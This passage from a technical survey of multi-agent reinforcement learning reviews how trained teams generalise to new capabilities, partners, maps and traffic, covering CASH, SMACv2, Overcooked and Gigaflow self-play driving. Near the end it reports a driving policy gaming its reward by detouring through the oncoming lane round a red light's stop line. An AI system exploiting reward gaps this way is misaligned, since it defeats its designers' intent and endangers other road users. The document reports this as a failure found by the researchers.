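A follow-up from the same group changed how the network uses capabilities. Fu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *CASH*, start from the idea that a different robot may need a different decision rule. Simply adding a few numbers to the input may not produce one. Their design has three parts:

$$z_i=f(o_i),\qquad \theta_i=h(o_i,\,c_i,\,c_{-i}),\qquad a_i=g_{\theta_i}(z_i).$$

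A recurrent network $f$ summarises what robot $i$ has observed. A second network $h$, called a hypernetwork, takes the current observation, the robot's capabilities and its teammates' capabilities $c_{-i}$, and produces the weights $\theta_i$ of a small network $g$ that chooses the robot's action. All robots share $f$ and $h$, but each has its own $g$, whose weights $h$ recalculates at every step. The system has 60% to 80% fewer trainable weights than the designs it was compared with.

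The experiments also include a policy, which Howell and colleagues did not have, that is trained with varied capabilities but does not receive them as input. It has a memory, so it could in principle infer a trait such as speed. A third policy simply receives capabilities as part of its observation.

In the firefighting task, three robots with different speeds and water capacities put out two fires. In the mining task, four robots collect two materials. The new teams in the table include robots with capabilities outside the training range. Each cell gives the success rate on the training teams, then on the new teams. MAPPO is a learning algorithm in which a critic with access to the whole team's information guides training.

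| Task and algorithm | No capability inputs | Capabilities added to the observation | CASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighting, QMIX | 0.54 → 0.49 | 0.97 → 0.56 | 0.96 → 0.67 |
| Firefighting, MAPPO | 0.21 → 0.15 | 0.71 → 0.43 | 0.71 → 0.68 |
| Mining, QMIX | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.98 → 0.83 | 1.00 → 0.88 |
| Mining, MAPPO | 0.61 → 0.43 | 1.00 → 0.74 | 0.98 → 0.83 |
| Average | 0.54 → 0.43 | 0.92 → 0.64 | 0.91 → 0.77 |

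Adding capabilities to the observation raised the average by about 0.38 on training teams and 0.21 on new ones. The hypernetwork made no difference on training teams but added about 0.13 on new ones. Each figure averages ten training runs that varied a lot, so single rows are less reliable than the overall pattern. The hypernetwork made a much larger difference when the policies instead learned by imitating an expert, from far fewer examples. In firefighting, it succeeded with 92% of new teams, compared with 8% for adding capabilities to the observation.

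In mining, success fell for every policy in the table even though the new teams could carry more than the training teams. Each of the four training robots could carry 0.5 in total, so a team could carry 2.0. In the new teams, three robots could carry 1.0 each and one could carry 0.25, so a team could carry 3.25. The difficulty therefore came from the unfamiliar abilities and not from a lack of capacity.

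### Varied training, capability inputs or both

The effects of varied training and capability inputs are hard to separate completely, because a policy trained with only one team always receives the same capability inputs and cannot learn what they mean. A fair comparison therefore includes three policies: one trained on a single team, one trained on many teams without capability inputs, and one trained on many teams with them.

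Fu and colleagues provide the last two. Most of the success above 0.54 on training teams depended on the inputs. Memory was a poor substitute for them, although it had allowed Peng and colleagues' robot arm to cope with unknown physics. The arm gets feedback on its physics at every step, while a firefighting robot may learn little about its water capacity before it reaches a fire.

None of these studies trained a shared policy on a single team and then tested it on the same new teams as the other policies, so we don't know how much of the uninformed policy's score of 0.43 on new teams came from varied training. Fu and colleagues trained a separate network for each robot on a fixed team, but such networks cannot control robots they were not trained for. On the team they were trained on, these networks did slightly worse than CASH and took longer to learn.

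Capability inputs were also unnecessary in some tasks. When Fu and colleagues trained mining teams of 12 robots, the policy without them succeeded with 89% of new teams under QMIX and 90% under MAPPO, compared with 87% and 88% for the policy with added capabilities. Differences between robots may matter less in a large team, where a suitable robot is usually free. In a simulated hunt with two sensing robots and two capturing robots, the inputs helped only when combined with CASH's hypernetwork. The average reward was 64.7 without the inputs, 61.1 with added capabilities and 89.2 with CASH.

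The hardware results are less certain. Fu and colleagues tested the best training run of each design in five episodes on the Robotarium, with capabilities from the training range. In the hunt, CASH averaged 96.6, compared with 69.4 for the design without capability inputs and 31.0 for the one with capabilities added to its inputs. In material transport, the three designs scored between 21.5 and 23.8, too close to rank.

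### SMACv2 and what random line-ups test

Policies could win many battles in the original StarCraft benchmark by memorising moves. Ellis and colleagues found only four maps where a policy without observations learned nothing useful. They also had a network predict QMIX's estimate of the team's future reward from the time step alone. For most of the battle, the network's error was only 5% to 10% of the average estimate.

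SMACv2 randomises units and starting positions. In some battles, the two armies start as mirror images on opposite sides of the map. In others, the enemy surrounds the agents' team. SMACv2 draws the units from three types per race. For Protoss, *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025) lists probabilities of 0.45 for a Stalker, 0.45 for a Zealot and 0.1 for a Colossus. Armies of the same size have the same units.

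Despite this variety, SMACv2 has no held-out line-ups. Five units of three types can form only 21 line-ups, all of which can occur in training. Rare line-ups hardly affect the score, since a Protoss team of five has three or more Colossi in fewer than 1% of battles. Training and testing use the same unit probabilities, although *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the benchmark as creating a shift between them. Mahajan and colleagues tested new team make-ups more strictly by holding some line-ups out of training.

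In the original experiments, teams won about half of their battles against armies of equal size and very few when their 20 units faced 23. Scores have improved since then, but the benchmark is still much harder than its predecessor. In *MAGIC* (2026), QMIX won 37% of Protoss battles with five units a side, MAPPO won 48%, and the paper's own method won 67%. That method won between 83% and 98% of battles on five of the predecessor's maps.

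Results from different papers are hard to compare. QMIX won about 62% of SMACv2 battles at normal sight range in Yu and colleagues' sight-range experiments, while *MASTARS* (2026) reports that QMIX's play on SMACv2 remained short of near-expert level. Higher reward also does not always mean more wins. In *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a new method earned slightly more reward than QMIX but won about as many battles.

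SMACv2 does not measure how much varied training helps. Measuring that would require training a team on a single line-up and testing it on the random line-ups.

### MARL-BattleGrounds: new maps and nearly lost positions

*MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes the newest benchmark in this area, a five-a-side fighting game whose agents have abilities that differ in kind. The classes are Mage, Warrior, Hunter, Rogue and Priest. The Priest, for instance, can heal but cannot attack. The Hunter can trap an enemy, but any damage frees it, so the Hunter's teammates have to avoid attacking it.

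The benchmark has 42 maps for training, five for choosing between policies and five for the final test. Hawili and colleagues trained six learning algorithms for about 250 million steps each. On the test maps, the strongest algorithm won 579 of 600 games against three scripted opponents, though it had lost to all three after 40 million steps. Learned teamwork can therefore carry over to unfamiliar maps.

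It did not carry over to eight hand-made endgames. Each starts from a nearly lost but winnable position, often with a badly wounded teammate, and the team has to win within 5 to 10 turns. The six trained teams and three scripted ones won 23 of 18,432 games, and no team did significantly better than random play in any endgame. In five of the eight endgames, almost every defeat came within two turns, usually because the enemy killed the most vulnerable teammate.

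The endgames resemble a test of resilience in Li and colleagues' sense, since play begins after the damage is done. But they also introduce new arenas and a very short time limit, so the failures could have several causes. The teams had trained only on full games with one agent of each class, so their training varied the map and the opponents but not the line-up or the damage at the start. The simulator can run other line-ups with little loss of speed, so it would suit an experiment that randomises them.

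Another test changed one agent's behaviour but kept its abilities the same. Hawili and colleagues replaced one member of the strongest team with an agent of the same class from another algorithm. The team's result fell in 24 of 25 cases, by between 0.8 and 7.2 points per game, and with four of the replacements the team lost more often than it won. The other four agents kept standing in their usual places, and the result fell more when the replacement stood further away from them. A capability vector would be identical before and after such a swap, so the team could not have detected the change from it.

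The best policy also falls well short of the best possible play. One of the game's designers, an expert player, controlled all five characters and beat it 21–4, 20–8 and 21–1, though with unlimited time to think.

### Robots that fail and agents that arrive during an episode

All the changes so far happened between episodes. Teams can also change during one, when a robot breaks down or a new agent arrives.

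Mahajan and colleagues extended their bound to the loss of a team member. If agent $n$ drops out and the others take over its influence in proportion to their own, the best achievable return changes by at most

$$\frac{a_n\,(s_{\max}+\gamma\,d\,V_{\text{mid}})}{\gamma(1-\gamma)}\,\Big\lVert\sum_{i<n}\frac{a_i\,c_i}{1-a_n}-c_n\Big\rVert_\infty .$$

The part between the bars compares the lost agent with the average of those that remain, so losing an agent with unusual abilities does the most harm. The formula also implies that losing one of four identical robots does no harm, because the model represents a team only by its average, although a real team of three would usually deliver less than a team of four.

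Fu and colleagues simulated partial failures by reducing one robot's capabilities halfway through an episode. The robot lost 75% of its speed in a transport task, or 75% of its sensing or capture radius in the hunt. The policies had not been trained on such failures, but those that take capabilities as input received the new values. The table gives average rewards.

| Policy | Transport, normal | Transport, after failure | Hunt, normal | Hunt, after failure |
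|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capability inputs | 2.3 | 0.1 | 64.7 | 56.3 |
| Capabilities added to the observation | 12.9 | 9.8 | 61.1 | 51.1 |
| CASH | 14.8 | 11.7 | 89.2 | 69.9 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that CASH adapts better to such changes. It earned the most after a failure, but it had also earned the most beforehand. In transport it lost 3.1 points, the same as the policy with added capabilities. In the hunt it lost 19.3 points, about twice as many as either of the others, and kept 78% of its reward, compared with 84% and 87% for the others. So the hypernetwork raised performance overall but did not make the team more robust to a sudden failure. Training with failures in some episodes might make the team more robust, but the experiment did not include such training.

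Arrivals are harder to handle than losses, because an agent may have to take in more information than it ever did in training. In *FLICKERFUSION*, Koh, Oh and colleagues (2024) studied arrivals in games such as Tag, where agents flee from pursuers. In one test, the agents had trained with one to four on each side. Each test episode began with one on each side, and one to three more joined later. Existing methods did worse when agents arrived during the episode, and worse still when the total was higher than any in training.

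Their remedy is to have each agent ignore some of what it sees. If training included at most $N^{\text{train}}$ agents of one type and $N^{\text{test}}$ are now present, every agent ignores

$$\max\big(0,\;N^{\text{test}}-N^{\text{train}}\big)$$

of them, chosen at random and redrawn at each step. The network then never receives more agents than it did in training. Training also hides agents at random, so the policy learns to cope with the gaps.

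Suppose a policy was trained with up to four pursuers and now faces six. At each step an agent ignores two of them at random, so it sees any given pursuer two thirds of the time and has a 1 in 27 chance of missing it three steps in a row. With a memory, it can keep track of all six. Koh and colleagues report that their method earns higher rewards than existing methods and varies less between training runs.

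The method assumes that agents can see the whole field. It also keeps the input looking like a game with four pursuers, so an agent that needs a different strategy against six would have to infer how many there are from the way they appear and disappear.

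## Overcooked: varied kitchens and unfamiliar partners

In Hawili and colleagues' swap test, a new teammate with the same abilities but different habits lowered a team's results. A policy that has to work with strangers, including people, therefore needs more than capability inputs. One surprising proposal is that varying the environment is enough, even if the policy trains only with itself.

Most of the evidence comes from Overcooked, a simplified version of a cooking video game. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) set out the usual rules. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, transfer the soup to a dish and serve it, which earns both cooks a reward of 20. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, wait, or interact with whatever is in front of it. Most studies use the same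 five kitchens. In one, Counter Circuit, the cooks can walk round a central counter in either direction or pass onions across it. In another, Forced Coordination, they have to hand objects over a counter to make any soup.

### Conventions and cross-play

In self-play, copies of one policy control all the agents. Two cooks can avoid each other if both always walk clockwise round the counter or both always walk anticlockwise. Once a policy has settled on one direction, neither copy gains by trying the other, but a cook that walks clockwise will collide with one that walks anticlockwise.

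Cross-play testing reveals this problem. Researchers train $N$ policies with the same algorithm but different random seeds, then pair them up. If $S(\pi_i,\pi_j,m)$ is the score of policies $i$ and $j$ in kitchen $m$, then

$$\text{self-play}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i S(\pi_i,\pi_i,m),\qquad \text{cross-play}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}S(\pi_i,\pi_j,m).$$

Policies can score far lower with unfamiliar partners than with copies of themselves. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which four agents start in the middle of a grid and have to reach four different goals, which they can share out in 24 ways. Policies trained in self-play scored 990 with their own copies and 77 with unfamiliar partners.

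The standard remedy is population-based training, which varies the partner. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) introduced a widely used version, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP). FCP trains a population of self-play policies from different seeds and saves copies of each at several stages of training, so the population includes both clumsy and skilled partners. It then freezes them and trains a new policy to play well with all of them. Each new kitchen normally requires a new population.

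Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, vary the kitchen instead. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), is domain randomisation combined with self-play. With $P$ for the population of partners and $\mathcal{M}$ for the distribution of kitchens, the two objectives are

$$\text{FCP:}\;\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_p\sim P}\big[S(\pi,\pi_p,m)\big]\qquad\qquad\text{CEC:}\;\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal{M}}\big[S(\pi,\pi,m)\big].$$

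Nothing in the CEC objective rewards playing well with strangers, so any such skill is a by-product.

### Two games with two goals

Jha and colleagues first tried CEC in a small grid game. Two agents start on opposite sides of an open grid and earn 3 points per step while they stand on different goal squares. Every step deducts 1 point. In the fixed version of the game, an ideal partner needs three steps to reach its goal and then collects a net 2 points on each of the remaining 97 steps. The total is 191 points out of a possible 200, or 0.955.

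CEC trained on random starting and goal positions, excluding the fixed version. It scored 0.931 (standard error 0.013) with unfamiliar partners in the fixed version. The shortfall is equivalent to reaching the goals about one and a half steps late. Self-play specialists trained on the fixed version but often clashed with unfamiliar partners there. FCP did better, but failed once the goals moved. CEC also handled 100 new arrangements, using no more computation than a self-play specialist.

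A likely reason is that "red goes up, blue goes down" stops working when the goals move, while "take the goal nearer to you" works almost anywhere. Separate training runs are then likely to produce the same rule, but this depends on the task having a rule that stands out.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, used a game in which both agents have to reach the same one of two goals. CEC did well with new goal positions when its partner was familiar. When the partner was also new, it scored about half as much as a method that had also trained with varied partners. Randomising the goal positions does not give agents a shared rule for choosing between them. One policy might always prefer the upper goal and another the left-hand one, and both habits would persist however much the positions varied. If unfamiliar partners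 chose the same goal half the time, one would expect roughly this score.

### Training in billions of kitchens

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that can produce up to $1.16\times10^{17}$ kitchens:

1. It picks the walls of one of the five standard kitchens at random.
2. It places the essential objects (onions, plates, pots and serving points) at random, but only where the cooks can reach them, so that every kitchen is solvable.
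3. It adds some extra objects and rotates the kitchen by a random amount.

Every method trained for 3 billion steps. At the software's top speed of 10 million steps a minute, one run takes about five hours. Zhang and colleagues use episodes of 256 steps, so a run covers about 12 million kitchens, a tiny fraction of the total.

The first test used the five standard kitchens, which the generator had left out. Each specialist had trained in the kitchen where it was tested, so it faced only a new partner, while CEC faced a new partner and a new kitchen. CEC still had the highest average cross-play score of the methods without further training. It beat FCP and E3T, a self-play method that mixes random actions into the partner's behaviour and trains a network to predict what the partner will do.

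High cross-play scores can be misleading if every seed learns the same convention. Jha and colleagues therefore also paired policies from different algorithms and calculated which algorithms would spread if agents kept switching to whichever did best with the current mix of algorithms. CEC and a fine-tuned version of it were the ones that spread.

In the second test, FCP and E3T scored zero in all 100 new kitchens from the generator. Although they had trained with varied partners, they had evidently learned routes through one particular kitchen rather than a general way to make soup.

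Both tests are closer to the training range than you might expect from the term "held-out kitchens". The 100 new kitchens come from the training distribution, and the five standard ones have the same walls as the training kitchens but different object positions. There are so many possible kitchens that almost any test kitchen would have been new to CEC, so excluding those five from training made little difference.

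Jha and colleagues also tested how specialising affects a generalist policy. They trained five copies of a CEC policy for another 100 million steps each (about 3% of its original training), with each copy in one of the standard kitchens. Cross-play scores in that kitchen rose substantially, but scores in the 100 new kitchens fell.

### Playing with people

Eighty people then played with the trained policies, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring, without knowing in advance how their partner would behave. CEC had not trained in either kitchen, but it scored significantly higher with people than FCP, which had. It scored lower than E3T, the best of the specialists.

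Although E3T scored higher, participants rated CEC the most adaptable and consistent partner, the least frustrating, and the most enjoyable to play with. It also collided with them less often than the other methods did. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC may have lost points by going along with people's plans when they played badly. E3T had also trained in those kitchens, which could explain its higher score even if the two were equally cooperative.

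The people's scores and ratings are stronger evidence than cross-play, which samples only the habits that one algorithm produces. But the study covers only two kitchens, both with wall layouts that appeared in CEC's training.

### A harder test

Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) got much worse results from varied kitchens in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*. Their generator scatters up to 15 walls and one or two objects of each kind over a grid, without copying the standard kitchens. They compared plain domain randomisation with three methods that choose or design training kitchens by difficulty, and trained agents with each method for about 400 million steps.

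In the five standard kitchens, the best network trained by domain randomisation averaged a reward of 4.2, or roughly one soup every five episodes. The best of the other methods, PAIRED, which trains a second network to design kitchens, averaged 13.1. A single policy trained on all five kitchens averaged 217, so the network could handle them. In 32 other kitchens, mostly rotated, mirrored or narrowed versions of simple rooms, domain randomisation averaged 13.1 and PAIRED averaged 19.9.

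PAIRED's policies also did poorly with unfamiliar partners. In Cramped Room, they averaged 72 with partners from an FCP population that had trained there. A cook that acted at random averaged 66 with the same partners, because one skilled cook can make the soup alone in that kitchen. Scores there are therefore a poor measure of cooperation. PAIRED's policies beat the random cook more clearly in Asymmetric Advantages, by 46 to 7, but the policy trained on the standard kitchens scored 126.

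### Do unsolvable kitchens explain the difference?

Ruhdorfer and colleagues did not check whether their generated kitchens could be solved, and found that about a quarter could not. Jha and colleagues point to this in distinguishing their own work. It is a natural suspect, but on its own it should do limited damage. If a fraction $u$ of kitchens is unsolvable, and $R$ is the reward for soup served, then

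$$\mathbb{E}[R]=(1-u)\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid\text{solvable}]+u\cdot 0.$$

The policy that maximises the right-hand average also maximises the left, because nothing a cook does in an unsolvable kitchen changes the reward. However, time spent in those kitchens is wasted practice. With $u$ at a quarter, 300 million of the 400 million steps were still useful, compared with 3 billion for CEC. Unsolvable kitchens may have hurt training somewhat more than this, because the agents also received temporary rewards for intermediate steps, which they could sometimes earn where no soup was possible. Many of the solvable kitchens also required long detours, so rewards were rare even there.

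A retest points instead to the range of kitchens used in training. Ruhdorfer and colleagues retrained Jha and colleagues' CEC agents, whose training kitchens were all solvable, and tested them on the 32 further kitchens. The agents averaged 0.46, against 13.1 for domain randomisation with the unchecked generator, so solvable training kitchens were clearly not sufficient. A plausible explanation is that CEC had trained within five sets of walls, which put the 32 kitchens outside its training range. Ruhdorfer and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and give few details.

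In *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025) kept the unchecked generator from their group's earlier experiment but changed the rest of the training. They trained policies for 1 billion steps in kitchens of five by five squares, then tested them with unfamiliar partners in three held-out kitchens.

| Training kitchens | Training partners | Average reward |
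|---|---|---|
| Random | Copies of the policy, as in CEC | 23.9 |
| Random | Random | 49.9 |
| Selected for learning value | Copies that act at random half the time | 44.0 |
| Selected together with the partner | Selected together with the kitchen | 58.9 |

The selection in the third row favours kitchens where the agents sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, which filters out unsolvable ones. Yet the result was no better than with random kitchens and random partners. The partners also differ between those two rows, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of selecting kitchens, but it gives no sign that unsolvable kitchens were the main obstacle.

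Varying the partners, by contrast, more than doubled the score. Part of that gain may come from the test partners, some of whom acted at random or stood still, which would favour a policy that had practised with erratic partners.

None of these papers includes the direct experiment, which would be to train the same method on the same generator with and without a solvability check. Until someone runs it, the overlap between training and test kitchens looks like the better explanation for the gap between the two projects, though the length of training is another possible explanation.

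### Retests in 2026

Kang and colleagues retrained CEC with its official code for the full 3 billion steps, using ten seeds. The table gives cross-play scores in four of the standard kitchens, and the average score when the policy plays with copies of itself. Their own method, state blocking, trains varied partners in a single kitchen by penalising them for entering certain states, so they have to find other ways to do the job.

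| Method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination | Average with strangers | Average with own copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 | 68 | 225 |
| FCP | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 | 160 | 154 |
| CEC | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 | 132 | 155 |
| State blocking | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 | 225 | 257 |

The main claim holds up. With unfamiliar partners, CEC scored about twice as much as self-play specialists, even though only the specialists had trained in the kitchens tested. However, CEC scored about 70 points less than the specialists when each policy played with copies of itself.

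The evidence is weaker for the claim that varied kitchens work better than varied partners. FCP beat CEC in three of the four kitchens, although it trained for only 30 million steps per kitchen. State blocking, with the same short training, beat both in all four. It also scored highest in all five standard kitchens when 40 people played with the policies. Unlike CEC, however, FCP and state blocking would need retraining for every new kitchen.

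Zhang and colleagues, a group that includes two of the researchers behind CEC, combined the two kinds of variety. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), trains six CEC policies, saves copies of each at early, middle and late stages, and then trains a new policy with these partners across the generated kitchens:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal{M},\;\pi_p\sim P}\big[S(\pi,\pi_p,m)\big].$$

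Jha and colleagues had tried a similar combination with standard networks and got poor results. CECP adds a training task in which the network predicts the next state of the kitchen. To predict well, it has to anticipate what its partner will do. Without this task, cross-play scores were clearly lower.

CECP beat CEC in the five standard kitchens and in 100 new ones. In a study with 73 people, it scored higher than CEC and four specialist methods in both Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring, and participants rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. The comparison left out E3T, the specialist method that had outscored CEC when playing with people. CECP also needs about seven times as much training as CEC, counting its six partners, and its kitchens come from the same generator, so it has not been tested on new walls either.

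From CECP's memory alone, a simple classifier could predict whether the partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and its accuracy improved during the episode. It could not do this with CEC's memory. CECP also changed its behaviour with the partner's skill. In Coordination Ring, for example, one pot held two onions and a nearer pot held one. With a skilled partner, CECP usually put its onion in the nearer pot and relied on the partner to add the last one. With a beginner, it tended to walk to the fuller pot to make sure that at least one soup got started.

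### What a new kitchen leaves unchanged

In Jha and colleagues' formal model, a new kitchen changes only the starting state, not the transition or reward functions. None of these experiments varies sight range, communication range or capabilities. The cooks always see the whole kitchen, so a CEC policy is in effect given its scenario parameters. The cooks exchange no messages and have identical abilities, and the only important thing each has to infer is its partner's skill.

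Overcooked may also be a poor test of coordination. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained policies on additional states that an unfamiliar partner might bring about, and found that this removed much of the difficulty of working with such partners. They concluded that most failures come from unfamiliar states, and that Overcooked poses few real coordination problems. Varied kitchens may help because they also expose a policy to many more states.

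Their new version of the game gives the cooks different information and adds chance events, and covering every state was no longer enough for them to coordinate well. Short sight and communication ranges also leave teammates with different information, so CEC's success with unfamiliar partners in the original game may not carry over to teams with these limits.

*NestRL* (2026) uses a closer match for capabilities, a version of Overcooked with six recipes in which partners differ in the recipes they can prepare. Combining such partners with a kitchen generator would show whether a policy can learn what an unfamiliar partner can do while also navigating a new kitchen.

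## Driving: self-play with randomised traffic and what later attempts found

Training in varied kitchens enabled a policy to cook with unfamiliar partners, although it had trained only with copies of itself. The largest trial of a similar method is in simulated traffic. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025) describes a single policy, trained at Apple, that drives every vehicle in a simulator called Gigaflow. One training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes under ten days on a machine with eight GPUs.

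Up to 150 road users share each simulated world. Each has its own destination and reward, so they are not a team in the Dec-POMDP sense, and they exchange no messages. They still have to merge, take turns at junctions and clear traffic jams without knowing each other's destinations. The policy is a small network with about three million weights and no memory. At each step it receives the vehicle's own state, the nearby road and traffic lights, and the size, position and velocity of the 20 nearest road users within 200 m.

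### What Gigaflow randomises

| Quantity | Values in training | Does the driver receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Length and width | 0.8–7 m and 0.8–3 m | Yes |
| Response to throttle and steering | 0.8–1.25 times normal | Yes |
| Acceleration limit | 1.7–3.75 m/s² | Yes |
| Top speed | 13–30 m/s | Yes |
| Penalties for colliding and for leaving the road | Weights of 0–3 each | Yes |
| Penalty for running a red light | Weight of 0–1 | Yes |
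| Weights for comfort, lane position, lane direction and reversing | A separate range for each | Yes |
| Destination | A random point and up to three waypoints | Yes |
| Starting state | Random position and heading, with 1–150 road users | Only what is nearby |
| Map | 128 stretched, sheared or mirrored versions of eight maps | Only what is nearby |
| Traffic lights | Random timings, with some lights missing or stuck on green | Current colour only |
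| Noise in the vehicle's state and movement | Size not stated | No |
| Erratic drivers | Up to 5% sometimes fail to see others; up to 10% brake at random | No |

The list does not include delays in sensing or control. The limit of 20 visible road users also stays fixed during training, although the network can accept more afterwards.

Each driver receives its own physical parameters and reward weights as inputs, but not those of other drivers, and it has no memory with which to infer them from how its neighbours have behaved. The physical parameters work like capability inputs in robot teams. In one test, a slim vehicle squeezed past an obstacle, a compact one made a U-turn and a larger one made a three-point turn. The reward weights let engineers choose a driving style after training. For example, a driver with a low weight for red lights is more likely to run them.

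### Three benchmarks without further training

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the finished policy on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. CARLA has routes of 1 to 3 km with staged hazards, while nuPlan and Waymax scenarios start from recorded moments in real traffic and last 8 to 14 seconds. In all three, the policy received exact positions instead of camera images. They compared it with specialist policies that other researchers had trained or hand-designed for one benchmark. Scores are out of 100.

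| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan (the Val14 set, with reactive traffic) | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 at most |

The Waymax score is the researchers' own formula, which multiplies progress by the share of scenes with no collision or off-road driving.

CARLA is the weakest of these tests of generalisation because the training maps were distorted copies of CARLA's own. The real streets in nuPlan and Waymax were new to the policy, and so were the errors in their recorded traffic lights. The other cars were also new to the policy, but they were predictable because variants of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controlled them in both. IDM is a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. Only the cars' starting positions and, in Waymax, their paths came from human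 drivers.

The policy was involved in 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all of them and judged five avoidable and the policy's fault. They attributed 56% to the IDM cars, which sometimes swerved into the policy's car, and most of the rest to scenes that began with a collision under way.

### Seventeen and a half years among copies

The best-known result comes from a different test, in which 50 copies of the policy drove together. Vehicles travelled just over 3 million km on average before hitting something or leaving the road, equivalent to 17.5 years of non-stop driving at about 20 km/h. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite a US average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km.

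The test conditions were easier than those in training. The researchers removed the noise from the vehicles' movement, restored normal traffic lights and gave every driver the same cautious reward weights. Drivers made 15 decisions a second instead of about three, saw up to 40 neighbours instead of 20, and perceived vehicles as slightly larger than they were, which left a safety margin. Most importantly, every driver ran the same policy, so the comparison with human crash rates means little.

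Driving among copies can hide a serious weakness. Each vehicle $i$ chooses its action by

$$a_i=\pi(o_i,c_i),$$

where $o_i$ is what it observes and $c_i$ lists its own size, physics and reward weights. Randomisation gives each vehicle a different $c_i$, but $\pi$ is the same for all of them. If the policy settles who goes first in a way that doesn't depend on $c_i$, every vehicle has the same habit, however much their brakes and steering differ.

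Suppose two cars reach a narrow gap at the same moment, and the policy has learned that the car on the left goes first. This always works when the other driver is a copy of the policy, even if the vehicles are lorries or bicycles. Now suppose a share $q$ of other drivers let the car on the right go first. When the policy's car is on the left and meets one of them, both drive into the gap. When it is on the right, both wait. The policy therefore fails in a share $q$ of its meetings with other drivers, but it never fails in self-play, however much vehicle size varies, so self-play would not reveal the problem.

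Gigaflow's erratic drivers offer some protection, because they force the others to leave room for mistakes, but the rest of the time they follow the same policy as everyone else. The policy also scored well among IDM cars, which shows that it can drive alongside at least one simple kind of driver it didn't train with. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did not run a cross-play test, which pairs drivers from separate training runs and which exposed incompatible habits in Overcooked.

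### Randomisation or scale?

The skills took a lot of practice to learn. In one diagnostic test, vehicles had to merge from several lanes into one to get around an obstruction. After 100 million training steps (counting each vehicle's steps separately), they drove out of their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion, some still failed from the far lane, and after 100 billion, all of them got through reliably. Traffic was randomised throughout training, so randomisation was not enough without the practice. This test doesn't show whether the same amount of practice in uniform traffic would have worked as well.

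In an ablation, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained versions without noise in vehicle movement, without randomised physics, with neither, without giving drivers their reward weights, and without randomising those weights. Each used about 30% of the full computing budget. They report the combined shortfall from a perfect score on nuPlan, Waymax and one set of CARLA routes, but only in a bar chart without numerical values, and they do not discuss which feature mattered most. The chart's scale ends at about 25 points for the three benchmarks together, so even the worst version averaged roughly 90 out of 100 or better.

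Varied physics and reward weights therefore account for a limited part of the benchmark scores. But every version had the same training budget, so the ablation cannot show whether more training would make up for less variety. It also kept the varied maps, traffic lights and erratic drivers. The benchmarks do not test unusual brakes or steering, where randomised physics should help most.

The learning algorithm also mattered. Gigaflow discards training samples in which the action turned out neither better nor worse than expected, which is about 80% of them. Most of these show routine driving. Without this filter, the policy levelled off at a much lower score on the same CARLA routes.

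### The attempt in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used a similar method at the University of Tartu, in the open simulator PufferDrive. They trained on a detailed map of their own city, where they hope to put the policy in a real car. They randomised vehicle size and reward weights, and gave drivers these values. They also varied tyre friction by 30% either way and the response to steering and acceleration by 10%, but hid these values from the drivers.

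Without the hidden variation in how cars respond to commands, the policies steered too much or too little in CARLA, whose cars respond in a more complicated way, and made no meaningful progress there. This is clearer evidence for randomised physics than anything in the Gigaflow paper. It also shows that a policy can benefit without receiving the randomised values. One of the two Tartu networks, a Transformer, had no memory to infer them from, yet it completed more of its routes than the other network, which had one. Presumably it learned to correct its steering at every step, which works for a range of responses.

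The policies still fell well short of Gigaflow. The CARLA figures are averages over the same three sets of routes.

| Result | Tartu, with memory | Tartu, Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA driving score | 25 | 23 | 95 |
| CARLA route completed | 48% | 77% | 98% |
| Waymax scenes with a collision or off-road excursion | 6.4% | 3.7% | 0.8% |

Sisask and colleagues watched recordings to find out why, and traced many of the failures to the rewards. Their simulator had no penalty for ignoring a stop sign, so the policies usually stopped only when another vehicle was coming. It did penalise crossing a red light's stop line, but that line covered only the lane entering the junction. In 16% of the red-light violations they inspected, the Transformer had driven round the line through the oncoming lane. Most of the others arose because CARLA defines a violation differently from their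 simulator. Randomising vehicle physics, over any range, would not have corrected faults like these.

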